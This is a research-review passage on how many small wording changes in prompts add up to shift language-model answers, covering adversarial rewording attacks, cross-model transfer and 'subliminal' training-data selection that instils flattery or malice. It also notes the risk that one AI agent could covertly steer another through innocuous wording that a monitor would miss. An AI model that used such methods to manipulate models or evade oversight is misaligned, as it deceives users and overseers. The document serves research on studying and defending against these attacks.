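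They built portions of the table from as many as 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. The table's singular values, which measure how much each further dimension improves the approximation, shrank as a power of the dimension's position in the order, with an exponent slightly above 1/2 for most models (0.536 for the open model OLMo-7B). If the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions gives the same relative accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas below 1/2 the number has to grow with the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure emerges during training. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) put the useful number of dimensions at about 10,000. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up, adds that logits have far more of this structure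 than raw probabilities, which is another reason to work in log-odds.

The effects of wording choices do not necessarily add. The formula makes log-odds linear in φ(h), but φ(h) could depend on the words of the prompt in a complicated way. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has exactly this structure if and only if it is equivalent to a simple machine that keeps a list of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads, so successive tokens combine by multiplication.

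To see the difference in an extreme case, suppose the machine's state is a single number that starts at 1, and each of twenty slots has two options, one that leaves the number alone and one that flips its sign. If the log-odds equal the final number, they are +1 after an even number of flips and −1 after an odd number. The table has rank one, yet each option has an average effect of zero, so the best additive model predicts zero for every combination of options. Golowich and colleagues show that their class of machines can compute parity functions like this one.

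Multiplication comes close to addition when each factor is near 1. If each of twenty wording choices multiplies the state by 1.02, the result is 1.49 times the original, while adding twenty increases of 0.02 gives 1.40. If half the choices multiply it by 1.02 and half by 0.98, the result is 0.996, while adding the changes gives 1. In such a model, the effects would look almost perfectly additive on random prompts and less so on extreme ones.

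### Choosing training data whose weak effects add

The same theory has had more direct success with training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, used it to choose training examples that teach a model a behaviour the examples don't mention. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each item has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They described the behaviour they wanted in a system prompt s, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, such as one telling the model that it loves owls. They then gave every item the score

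[ln P(r⁺ | p, s) − ln P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [ln P(r⁺ | p) − ln P(r⁻ | p)]

The score is the number of nats by which the instruction strengthens the model's preference for r⁺ over r⁻. If log-probabilities are inner products, the score measures how far the item points in the direction of the behaviour. Most items are unrelated to owls but still have a small positive or negative score. The researchers kept the items with the highest scores and fine-tuned models on them without the instruction.

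In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), the researchers used the model OLMo-2-7B to score a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept the top tenth. When the target was an animal, they removed every item that mentioned it. When it was a foreign language, they used only English items. The fine-tuned models still mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, or replied in the foreign language. In one example, advice about household budgeting included an elephant in the bushes.

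Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got similar results in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a smaller OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 response pairs, aiming for either flattery or malice. They then trained five models, four of them unrelated to the one used for selection, on the selected pairs. In all five, the targeted trait became stronger than it was before training and stronger than after training on random pairs.

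A training set has far more slots than a prompt, so selecting what fills them can achieve a ratio closer to that for images. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest 25,000 of 740,000 would average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Their total would exceed the average total for random selections of the same size by about 350 times the standard deviation of those totals.

These experiments are good evidence that many weak effects can accumulate across training examples, but they don't establish that effects add within a prompt. Training minimises a sum with one term for each example, so the procedure itself involves some addition. Syla and Li's derivation also assumes that the vectors ψ barely change during fine-tuning and are approximately the same across models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe their wording effects as the counterpart of this process within a prompt, but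 no training objective sums over a prompt's slots.

### Why the architecture doesn't guarantee addition

Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, use addition extensively. Each layer computes a vector for each token and adds it to a running total known as the residual stream. Even so, the effects of separate changes to the input do not necessarily add.

Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why this doesn't follow. If someone adds a vector v to the residual stream at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different contribution, so the final total is not the old one plus v. Those contributions are nonlinear because each layer contains a normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard size, and a small network with a nonlinear activation function. Attention, which mixes in information from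 other tokens, complicates them further. The scores are linear only in the last layer's output.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger claim for simplified transformers. An attention head averages the tokens' vectors, using weights that must sum to 1. If a prompt consists of one word repeated, the average is the same however many times the word appears. An additive model would have to add the word's contribution once for each repetition, so a single-layer transformer of this type can't reproduce such a model.

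The proof concerns texts of varying length and omits the word-order information that real models use. It doesn't rule out addition in a template with a fixed number of slots, where an equally weighted average is a sum divided by a constant. But attention weights depend on the words. Suppose ten slots each receive 10% of the attention, and a new wording in one slot doubles its raw weight. That slot's share rises to 18.2%, and every other slot's share falls to 9.1%, which weakens their effects by about 9%. If the new wording multiplied the raw weight by ten instead, the other slots would lose almost half their influence.

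Normalisation works similarly, since a cue that lengthens a vector reduces the influence of everything else in it. Both mechanisms suggest that addition should be a good approximation when there are many weak cues and a poor one when a single cue dominates. Hewitt speculates that the residual stream makes functions with roughly additive effects easier to learn, in which case additivity would result from training and the design would not guarantee it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler do not explain the additivity they observed, and propose looking for a mechanism in an open model or in a small transformer trained for the purpose.

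## Experiments that stack many harmless wording choices

Neither the theories nor the architecture guarantees that the effects of wording add, so this has to be tested. Boix-Adsera and Tessler filled prompt templates with randomly chosen wordings and estimated the effect of each wording from the models' answers. They then combined wordings that shifted the answers in the same direction and checked whether the resulting prompts shifted them by as much as the sum of the separate effects.

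### Templates, questions and models

Each prompt was a passage with slots followed by a fixed question. The researchers used four kinds of passage:

- a list of ten different animals, drawn from a pool of 200
- the twenty-sentence walking story, with ten paraphrases of each sentence
- the same story with each sentence either clean or containing one typo, which could be two swapped letters, a missing letter, a doubled letter, a lower-case first letter or a missing full stop
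- a block of metadata in JSON, a common data format, with fields such as region, priority and number of retries

The model was asked whether it preferred the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or whether it was conscious. For each question, it had to give one of two fixed answers.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran all twelve combinations on 16 freely downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Ten were Qwen models, and the rest were versions of Gemma, Llama, Phi and OLMo. All of them answered without first writing out any reasoning. For each of the 192 cells (one model, one kind of passage and one question), the researchers measured the log-odds on 12,000 random prompts.

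They fitted the additive model by ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. The amount of data supporting each coefficient varies greatly across the four kinds of cue.

| Cues | Slots | Options per slot | Numbers to fit | Appearances of each option in a given slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 200 | 1,991 | about 60 |
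| Paraphrases | 20 | 10 | 181 | about 1,200 |
| Typos | 20 | 6 | 101 | about 2,000 |
| Metadata | 12 | 6 | 61 | about 2,000 |

The animals need so many numbers because the same animal can have a different effect in first place than in tenth.

### How well a sum predicts the answer

The researchers measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in log-odds that the model predicts, on prompts left out of the fitting. The median R² across cells was about 0.75, and 90% of cells fell between 0.54 and 0.93. Average R² was lowest for typos and highest for metadata.

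An R² of 0.75 is good but far from exact, since the typical prediction error is still half as large as the typical variation between random prompts. At 0.54 the error is about two-thirds as large, and at 0.93 about a quarter. Very little of this error can be measurement noise, because anyone running an open model can read its log-odds directly. For the animals, some of it probably comes from having only 60 examples for each number estimated. The rest comes from interactions between cues, which Boix-Adsera and Tessler examined separately.

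A model that fits random prompts could still fail on extreme ones, because random prompts almost never contain twenty cues that all shift the answer in the same direction. The researchers therefore tested increasingly extreme new prompts, choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(τβ), where β is the option's estimated effect in nats and τ is adjustable. When τ is 0, all options are equally likely. When τ is 2, an option whose effect is half a nat higher than another's is chosen 2.7 times as often. At large values of τ, the option with the highest β is chosen almost every time. The measured log-odds generally followed the predictions far beyond the range of the random prompts.

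To find the extremes, the researchers ran the 100 prompts with the highest predictions and the 100 with the lowest, then kept the prompts with the highest and lowest measured log-odds. Testing 100 candidates at each end makes the method less sensitive to errors in the additive model.

In tests on eight models with the number question, allowing an animal to appear more than once in a list sometimes widened the range of answers, but the sum predicted the answers less well. The additive model had been fitted only to lists without repeats, so these tests changed the conditions as well as testing addition. The result is also consistent with the proof by Leemann and colleagues about repeated words.

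### What stacking gains over random search

The gap in log-odds between the highest and lowest prompts averaged about 10 times the standard deviation of random prompts. If effects add exactly, the formula in the previous section predicts ratios of about 14 for paraphrases, 11 for typos and 9 for metadata. With an R² of 0.75, the additive part has only 87% of the total standard deviation (the square root of 0.75), which lowers the predictions to about 12, 10 and 8. The measured average is therefore about what we would expect if effects mostly add.

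If the log-odds of random prompts follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values among the 12,000 prompts used for fitting would be about 7.8 standard deviations apart. Stacking produced a range of ten standard deviations, which is only about a quarter wider than the researchers could have got by picking the two most extreme prompts in their sample.

The additive model's main advantage is that it requires far fewer tests than random search. A random prompt lies 5 standard deviations above the average about once in 3.5 million tries, so a random search for a pair of prompts 10 standard deviations apart would need millions of tests, whereas Boix-Adsera and Tessler needed 12,200. A more careful search might find even wider ranges. They suggest collecting new data near the predicted extremes and refitting the model, so the ranges they report are lower limits on what someone choosing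 the wording could achieve.

A wide range in log-odds doesn't always change the answer, especially if the model's starting probability is close to 0% or 100%. Animal lists flipped the more likely answer for most models and questions, while the other cues did so less reliably.

### How many slots share the work

One powerful cue could produce the whole range while the rest contributed almost nothing. To check for this, the researchers calculated each slot's contribution g, which is the estimated effect of its filling in the highest prompt minus that of its filling in the lowest. They then computed the effective number of slots:

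L_eff = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L)² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_L²)

If all L slots contribute equally, L_eff equals L. If a single slot does everything, it equals 1.

| Model | Cues | Question | L_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Paraphrases | Consciousness | 17.6 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Typos | One harm for five | 16.9 of 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Animals | One harm for five | 9.3 of 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | Metadata | 5 or 7 | 4.0 of 12 |

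The value of 17.6 is close to the most even result one could reasonably expect. Even if the effects in all twenty slots came from the same normal distribution, chance differences between the slots alone would reduce L_eff to about 18.7. The metadata result is much less even. Its L_eff is 4.0, the value that would result if one field supplied just under half of the range and the other eleven shared the rest equally.

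The dominant field in that case was the priority level. The prompt that made Qwen3-14B answer "5" listed a priority of 5 and 5 retries, while the prompt that made it answer "7" listed a priority of 6 and 4 retries. OLMo-2-7B's prompts showed the same pattern. The metadata gives no reason to prefer a number, but Qwen3-14B's "5" prompt contains the answer twice. This is much less surprising than a paraphrase changing a moral judgement, and metadata's high R² on this question is weak evidence that many faint cues add.

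### How weak the cues are

Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe their cues as individually weak. L_eff can't confirm this, because it measures how evenly the slots contribute and would be just as high if every slot were strong.

Their most striking example, the six-sentence story that opens this report, fails the test. They also looked for paraphrases of the story that pushed Qwen3-8B towards "no", and reduced the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%. That is a log-odds of −15.2, compared with −2.75 for the original story and +7.3 for the version that produced "yes". The two extremes are 22.5 nats apart, an average of about 3.75 nats per sentence.

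This average holds even if the sentences' effects don't add. Someone could turn one extreme story into the other by replacing one sentence at a time, and the six changes in log-odds would sum to 22.5 nats. At least one replacement must therefore move the log-odds by 3.75 nats or more, which multiplies the odds by over 40. If the probability of "yes" starts at 13%, a change of that size raises it to 87%, so rewording a single sentence about a walk can be enough to reverse the answer.

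The other examples vary widely. The next table shows the distance between the two extreme prompts divided by the number of slots. Where the researchers give probabilities only as 0.00 and 1.00, the table uses the smallest distance consistent with rounding.

| Model | Cues | Distance between extremes (nats) | Average per slot | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 paraphrases | 22.5 | 3.75 | 43 |
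| Gemma-2-9B | 20 paraphrases | at least 10.6 | at least 0.53 | at least 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 typos | 5.4 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 20 typos | 2.7 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Individual typos have a weak effect on GPT-5.6-terra, a closed OpenAI model. Changing one sentence from its least to its most favourable typo would on average move a probability of 50% to about 53%, a difference too small to notice without a very large test.

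Even this is far larger than the effect of a pixel. In the worked example for images, moving an input number from its lowest to its highest permitted value shifted the score by 0.00014 nats. The average sentence has about 27,000 times that effect in the six-sentence story and about a thousand times in the GPT-5.6-terra story. The linear explanation of adversarial images relies on steps that get smaller as they get more numerous. These prompts have no counterpart to such steps, because changes that look negligible to a reader often have a sizeable effect on the model.

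### What the chosen cues have in common

The cues in the extreme prompts are often less arbitrary than the word "irrelevant" suggests. The animals that led Qwen2.5-32B to reject causing one harm to prevent five include a penguin, a guinea pig and well-liked mammals such as the red panda. The ones that led it to accept the harm include a wasp, a rat, a viper, a locust and a hornet. When asked whether it was conscious, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered "yes" after a list with a chimpanzee, an orca and a dolphin, and "no" after one with a python, a hornet and a locust. A person could probably guess which way each list would push the model, even though none of the lists is an argument.

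Typos carry no such associations, but the chosen typos also follow a pattern. In the version of the story that made Gemma-2-9B deny being conscious, 12 of the 20 sentences have no full stop and 3 contain a misspelling. In the version that made it claim to be conscious, 3 have no full stop and 16 contain a misspelling. Filling the slots at random would give an average of about 3 missing full stops and 10 misspellings. The model seems to respond similarly to the same kind of error wherever it occurs, so a few numbers, one for each kind of error, might predict much of what the 101 fitted numbers do.

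This may partly explain why the effects add up, a question Boix-Adsera and Tessler leave open. Twenty missing full stops may act as twenty pieces of evidence about the same thing, such as the kind of writer or document the text comes from. That would fit the theory of hidden sources, but nobody has tested it on these prompts.

Random filling treats the sentences as independent, so it almost never produces a story in which most sentences lack a full stop. But a person who habitually omits full stops will fill every slot the same way without intending anything by it, and their prompts may fall far outside the range that random prompts usually cover. The standard deviation of random prompts may therefore understate how much a model's answers vary between actual users.

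### Models that reason before answering

The researchers tested whether a model would stop being swayed by animal lists if it reasoned about the question first. They used Qwen3-8B with limits of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and several closed models available only through their makers' services.

A reasoning model's final answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the researchers could not read the log-odds from a single calculation. They instead asked for one answer to each random prompt and fitted the additive model to the results by logistic regression, which estimates log-odds from yes-or-no outcomes. This method takes more data for the same accuracy. They used 20,000 random prompts for each test of an open model and between 2,500 and 12,000 for each test of a closed one.

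Sampling also makes it easy to overstate the result. Suppose 40 candidate prompts all have a true probability of 80%, and each gets 10 trials. At least one will almost certainly score 10 out of 10, and reporting that score would suggest a probability of 100%. To avoid this, the researchers used separate trials to choose a prompt and to estimate its probability. For GPT-5.6-terra, they ran 10 trials of each of the 40 candidates at each end, ran the best two another 48 times to choose a winner, and then ran the winner 100 more times. The published probability is based only on those last 100 answers.

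| Model and reasoning effort | Cues | Answer measured | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (low, medium and high) | Animals | "Yes" to being conscious | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | Animals | 5 rather than 7 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6-terra (low) | Typos | "Yes" to one harm for five | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (medium) | Themes of an essay collection | Disagreeing with one harm for five | 0.08 | 0.76 |

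Each figure is based on 100 answers, which gives margins of error of at most about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain any of these differences. The more likely answer also flipped in many of the tests on the two open reasoning models, so reasoning does not remove the effect, at least at these settings.

It is much less clear how common the effect is in closed models. Before running the full experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler estimated each model's usual answer from 100 random prompts. They then picked three cells in which the answer wasn't already nearly certain, because measuring a probability close to 0 or 1 takes many more samples. But this procedure leaves out cases where a model gives the same answer to every random prompt, and those models may well be hard to sway with wording. The GPT-5.6-sol result was an addition with its own cues and phrasing. Its themes included "mercy",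 "sacrifice" and "violence", which are relevant to a question about causing harm.

These results are weaker evidence than those for the open models that the effects add up. They show that prompts chosen with an additive model have a strong effect, which only requires the estimated effects to have roughly the right signs. For Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers used an even simpler model with one number per animal, regardless of position, and tested only one candidate prompt for each extreme. Even this crude method moved the answer from one extreme to the other, which suggests that the effect is easy to find, but not that the log-odds are an exact sum.

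### Prompts that work on other models

An attacker who can't run thousands of tests on a target model might develop prompts on a different one. To test this, Boix-Adsera and Tessler took the prompts they had found with the highest and lowest log-odds for each of the 16 non-reasoning models and ran them on the other 15. They counted a transfer as successful if the second model's log-odds were also higher on the first prompt than on the other.

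Most pairs of models passed, and pairs from the same family did best. Animal lists and some of the paraphrases and metadata transferred significantly more often than chance, but typos did not.

The test is easy to pass, because a model passes half the time by luck and the size of its response doesn't matter. The choice of models also makes passing easier, since ten of the sixteen are Qwen models and 90 of the 240 possible transfers are from one Qwen model to another. The researchers also compared the sizes of the responses and found that the average shift in the second model was generally in the intended direction.

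The difference between animals and typos makes sense if models learn similar meanings for words but process misspellings differently. For example, a misspelled word breaks into different tokens in different models, while "hornet" has much the same associations in all of them. Crawford and colleagues found a similar division in image classifiers, where some attacks exploited patterns common to all the networks and others exploited patterns specific to one. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also draw a comparison with images. They suggest that each cue may be weakly correlated with an answer in the training data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for faint image patterns, but they haven't tested this.

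They also warn that one AI agent might steer another through the wording of ordinary messages, which a monitor looking for suspicious instructions would miss. The transfer results make this conceivable for word lists but support it less for typos. No experiment here had one model write such a message to another.

### Rewording questions that have right answers

Developers have little reason to train a model to answer consistently when asked whether it prefers 5 to 7, because the answer has no consequences. A model could be easy to sway on questions like this and still answer questions of fact consistently. Research on paraphrase attacks covers questions of fact, but it doesn't measure whether the effects of separate wording changes add.

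*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewordings that make a model answer multiple-choice exam questions wrongly. It starts with 347 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, that all the attacked models had answered correctly. One language model suggests rewordings of a question. The method keeps those that raise the target model's probability of the most tempting wrong answer, and a second language model discards any that change the question's meaning. The next round starts from the remaining rewordings, and the search runs for up to about 30 rounds. In one example, "24 = 2p" becomes a question about which number gives 24 when doubled.

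The target model answered each question up to 30 times. The attack counted as a success if at least one response chose a wrong option and defended it with an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% |

The figures for the original wording are high because the test is lenient to the attacker, counting a model as broken if it errs once in 30 attempts. The increase over those figures is more useful. For OpenAI's small models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, it was at least 20 percentage points on most subjects but smaller in subjects such as law and chemistry, where many questions mainly test knowledge.

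The increase is partly an artefact of the checking model, which accepted too many rewordings. Two people reviewed a sample of its decisions; one judged that 23% of the accepted rewordings were not equivalent to the original questions, and the other judged that 32% were not. If a similar share of the successful attacks changed the question, much of the increase for the two Llama models could disappear, but most of the increase for Qwen would remain. All paraphrase attacks have this problem, because a search that rewards wrong answers tends to find rewordings that change the meaning but are mistakenly accepted.

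Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied this method and several others to a task closer to commercial use. The model has to answer a question from a given document, and the attacker may reword the question but can't change the document. One of their datasets, FaithEval, contains documents written to contradict common knowledge, so a model has to rely on the text rather than what it learned in training.

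On FaithEval, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answers that followed the document fell from 72% to 22% when an adapted version of the SECA search reworded the questions. On easier questions with ordinary documents, the share fell from 100% to 76%. Across ten models, Sharma and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to rewording, although larger models did better on the original questions. Their automatic check of meaning matched the judgments of two human reviewers about as closely as the checking model in SECA did, so some of these rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning.

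These results show that wording can also determine answers that matter, but not that many small effects added up to produce them. A search of this kind tries whole rewordings and keeps whatever works, so it would succeed just as well by finding one unusual phrase with a large effect. The results on open models give some reason to doubt that small substitutions are enough in a short question. Swapping single words for synonyms turned at most 11% of the good answers into bad ones, while rewriting the whole question did so in 15% to 61% of cases. The synonym method may have been a worse search, but a question of a dozen words also has far fewer places to change the wording than a story of twenty sentences.

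*REALISTA* (2026), by several of the researchers behind SECA, comes closer to adding up changes. For each question, it first collects a set of valid rewordings and represents each one as a direction in the model's internal vector space. It then searches for the most harmful weighted combination of these directions, much as an attack on an image combines changes to many pixels. The combination must correspond to a sentence that means the same thing as the original question. On open models, the method did about as well as earlier realistic attacks, or better. It also succeeded against large reasoning models that answered in their own words, where the earlier attacks had failed.

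The success of *REALISTA* suggests that mixing rewordings can reach prompts that testing them one by one would miss. But an optimiser can exploit a combination of edits whether their effects simply add up or reinforce each other. To tell which is happening, researchers have to measure the effects of the edits both separately and together.

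## How much of a prompt's effect is additive

Measuring edits both separately and together is practical when each slot has only two options. Ten such slots give 2^10 = 1,024 prompts, so a researcher can run all of them and split the model's response exactly into the effects of single slots, pairs of slots and larger groups. The additive models in the previous section can't separate these effects, because their errors mix interactions between cues with the uncertainty of fitting many numbers to a random sample.

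### Separate and joint effects

Label one option in each slot +1 and the other −1, so that a string of signs x₁, x₂, …, x_L describes each prompt. Any quantity f that depends on the prompt, such as the log-odds of an answer, then equals exactly one sum of the form

f(x) = Σ c_S · (product of the signs x_i for the slots i in S)

with one coefficient c_S for every set S of slots. This is the Boolean Fourier expansion. The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f over all prompts. Sets of one slot give the separate effects, sets of two give the pair effects, and so on. To find c_S, multiply each prompt's log-odds by the product of its signs in S, then average the results over all prompts.

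Suppose each of three sentences appears either in its original wording (−) or as a paraphrase (+). The log-odds in this table are invented.

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Log-odds (nats) | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| + | + | − | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| + | − | + | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| + | − | − | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| − | + | + | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| − | + | − | −1.0 | −0.8 |
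| − | − | + | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| − | − | − | −1.8 | −2.0 |

The four prompts that paraphrase sentence 1 average 1.0 and the other four average −1.0, so the coefficient of x₁ is 1.0. Working out the others in the same way gives

f = x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 0.4x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂x₃

The term 0.4x₁x₂ means that the effect of paraphrasing sentence 2 depends on sentence 1. Averaged over the two versions of sentence 3, paraphrasing sentence 2 raises the log-odds by 2.0 nats if sentence 1 is also paraphrased and by 0.4 nats if it isn't.

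The variance of f over all prompts equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here it is 1.72. The separate effects account for 1.52 (88%), the pair interaction for 0.16 (9%) and the three-way interaction for 0.04 (2%). No additive model could reach an R² above 0.88 on these eight prompts, however much data it was fitted to.

### Lists of irrelevant animals

Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran this analysis on lists of ten animals, each followed by the question of whether the model preferred 5 or 7. They drew 20 animals at random from a pool of 2,500, assigned two to each slot and measured the log-odds for all 1,024 possible lists. They did this for 16 draws on each of two models.

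In Qwen2.5-7B, separate effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, and adding pair effects brought the total to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, separate and pair effects together accounted for 95.2%. If each list's log-odds were unrelated to the others', separate effects would account for only about 1% of the variance, since they are 10 of the 1,023 coefficients that contribute to it.

Ten slots form 45 pairs, so the pairs' share in Qwen is divided among many small effects. A typical pair effect was about a sixth as large as a typical separate effect. Larger groups mattered even less, and those of seven or more animals accounted for about 0.04% of the variance. The share also fell steadily as groups got larger in lists of 12 and 14 animals. Separate effects dominated again when the researchers replaced the animals with ten sentences, each with one paraphrase.

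Because the researchers measured every list, the unexplained 12.7% in Qwen is entirely due to interactions. This result is cleaner than the median R² of 0.75 on random prompts, but it is also much narrower, covering only two models of similar size and one question with no right answer. It also leaves out typos, which had the lowest average R² in the main experiments.

Pair effects do not change the distance between a prompt and its opposite. Reversing every sign leaves x₁x₂ unchanged, so a pair effect moves both prompts equally. In the three-sentence example, the separate effects predict a distance of 4.0 nats between the all-paraphrase and all-original prompts. The actual distance is 4.4 nats, and the extra 0.4 comes entirely from the effect of the group of three.

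### Deleting parts of a relevant text

Other researchers have tested additivity to find which parts of a document led a model to its answer. They treat each sentence or word as a slot with two options, keep or remove. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, removed random sets of sentences and recorded the probability that the model would still produce its original response. They converted that probability to log-odds and fitted an additive model by LASSO, a form of regression that sets most contributions to zero.

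In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two shortened copies of the text were enough for a good fit, because two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA) and summaries of news stories. The additive model generally ranked random deletions by their effect on the response better than methods based on the language model's attention weights, its gradients or similarity of meaning. A follow-up, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), kept the additive form but used a learned predictor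 to estimate each contribution from the attention weights. This also worked for passages of a model's own written reasoning.

Predictions can rank effects well even if they estimate the sizes poorly. A correlation of 0.7 between predictions and results corresponds to an R² of only 0.49. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured R² directly in *SPEX*. They replaced random sets of words or sentences with a placeholder, fitted models with and without interactions, and tested each model on 10,000 new random replacements per text. Their datasets were film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a set of paragraphs with questions that require counting, adding or sorting.

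The table compares their results for the shortest texts in each dataset with those for the animal lists. Each column adds larger groups to the model.

| Input | Model | Separate effects | With pairs | With threes | With fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 irrelevant animals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | DistilBERT | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
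| DROP, 32–63 words | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |

The effects of changes to short film reviews are about as additive as those for the animal lists, at least for DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify the reviews' sentiment. For the questions in HotpotQA and DROP, the sum of the separate effects explains less than half of the variance.

Longer texts need another method, because a text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 possible deletions. SPEX assumes that most Fourier coefficients are close to zero. It runs the model on deletions chosen so that the results combine the coefficients into a few hundred sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Changing the deletions slightly flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words it involves, and a decoder for error-correcting codes uses the pattern to identify those words. A text of 500 to 970 words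 takes about 39,000 runs.

Including interactions raised the R² from 0.59 to 0.71 for reviews of more than 1,000 words, using only about 82 coefficients on average, and from 0.53 to 0.63 for HotpotQA texts of 64 to 127 sentences. These gains understate the total effect of interactions, because the method still left 29% of the variance unexplained for the reviews and 37% for HotpotQA.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. The method relies on the fact that strong interactions usually build on smaller ones. In film reviews and image captions, dropping one input from a strong group left another strong group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so the researchers trained an ensemble of trees to imitate the language model and extracted the interactions from the trees. The resulting models predicted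 the effects of deletions about 15% to 25% better than purely additive ones. On the film reviews and captions, the additive models stopped improving as the researchers collected more data, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap.

### Why relevant text can be less additive

Two facts that are useless alone may give the answer together. Suppose a model's log-odds are high if two sentences are both present and low otherwise. If each sentence is absent half the time, the sentences' separate effects account for 67% of the variance and their interaction for 33%. If three sentences are needed, the separate effects account for only 43%. The shares are the same if any one of the sentences is enough, in which case deleting one has no effect as long as another remains.

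HotpotQA's questions require this kind of combination, and human annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each one. In one 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction Kang and colleagues found was among the three marked sentences.

Negation also causes interactions, as in the earlier example of "not good". Kang and colleagues discuss the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods assign a positive effect to both "never" and "fails" and miss the double negative.

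Words can also interact when together they evoke something familiar. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest influences towards the wrong answer was a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suggest that the model had overlearned the standard version of the puzzle.

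A list of animals gives a model much less to combine, since "hornet" doesn't change the meaning of "red panda". This plausibly explains the difference between the first and third rows of the table, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Removing a sentence is a much bigger change than paraphrasing it, and effects that multiply look more additive when they are small.

How additive the effects appear also depends on the scale. For HotpotQA and DROP, Kang and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the words in the original answer, which can't rise above zero. Suppose an answer starts with log-odds of −4 and each of two sentences adds 4 nats. Its log-probability rises from −4.02 to −0.69 with the first sentence and to −0.02 with the second. The effects are additive in log-odds, but in log-probability the separate effects account for only 82% of the variance. Part of the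 apparent interaction in those two datasets may therefore come from the choice of scale.

None of these deletion tests reworded a relevant sentence while keeping its meaning, so they don't show whether the effects of paraphrasing an exam question or a source document would be additive, as they mostly were for the walking story.

### Average fit and the worst prompt

R² describes the average error over random prompts. At the median R² of 0.75, the typical error is only half the standard deviation of the log-odds, but the errors need not be spread evenly. If a fraction q of prompts all have the same error, and σ is the standard deviation of random prompts, that error can be as large as

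σ · √((1 − R²) / q)

With an R² of 0.75, the additive prediction could be off by 5 standard deviations for one prompt in a hundred, which is about as far as the stacked prompts typically lie from the average. It could be off by 500 for one prompt in a million. The twenty-sentence story has 10^20 versions, so R² puts no useful limit on the error for any single one.

Even the excellent fit for ten animals allows a large error on a single list. In Qwen, separate and pair effects leave 3.2% of the variance unexplained. If all of that came from one of the 1,024 lists, that list's log-odds would differ from the prediction by 5.7 standard deviations. All ten separate effects together can move a list by at most 3 standard deviations from the average, so the unexplained part could, in principle, be larger than everything the additive model describes.

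Real models are probably much smoother than this, and the log-odds of stacked prompts did generally follow the additive predictions. But that test covers only the prompts that the additive model selects. It would miss a prompt that works because of one unusual combination of words, and any defender who searched the same way would miss it too. A certificate would need a limit on the largest error, and random sampling can't provide one without further assumptions about the model.

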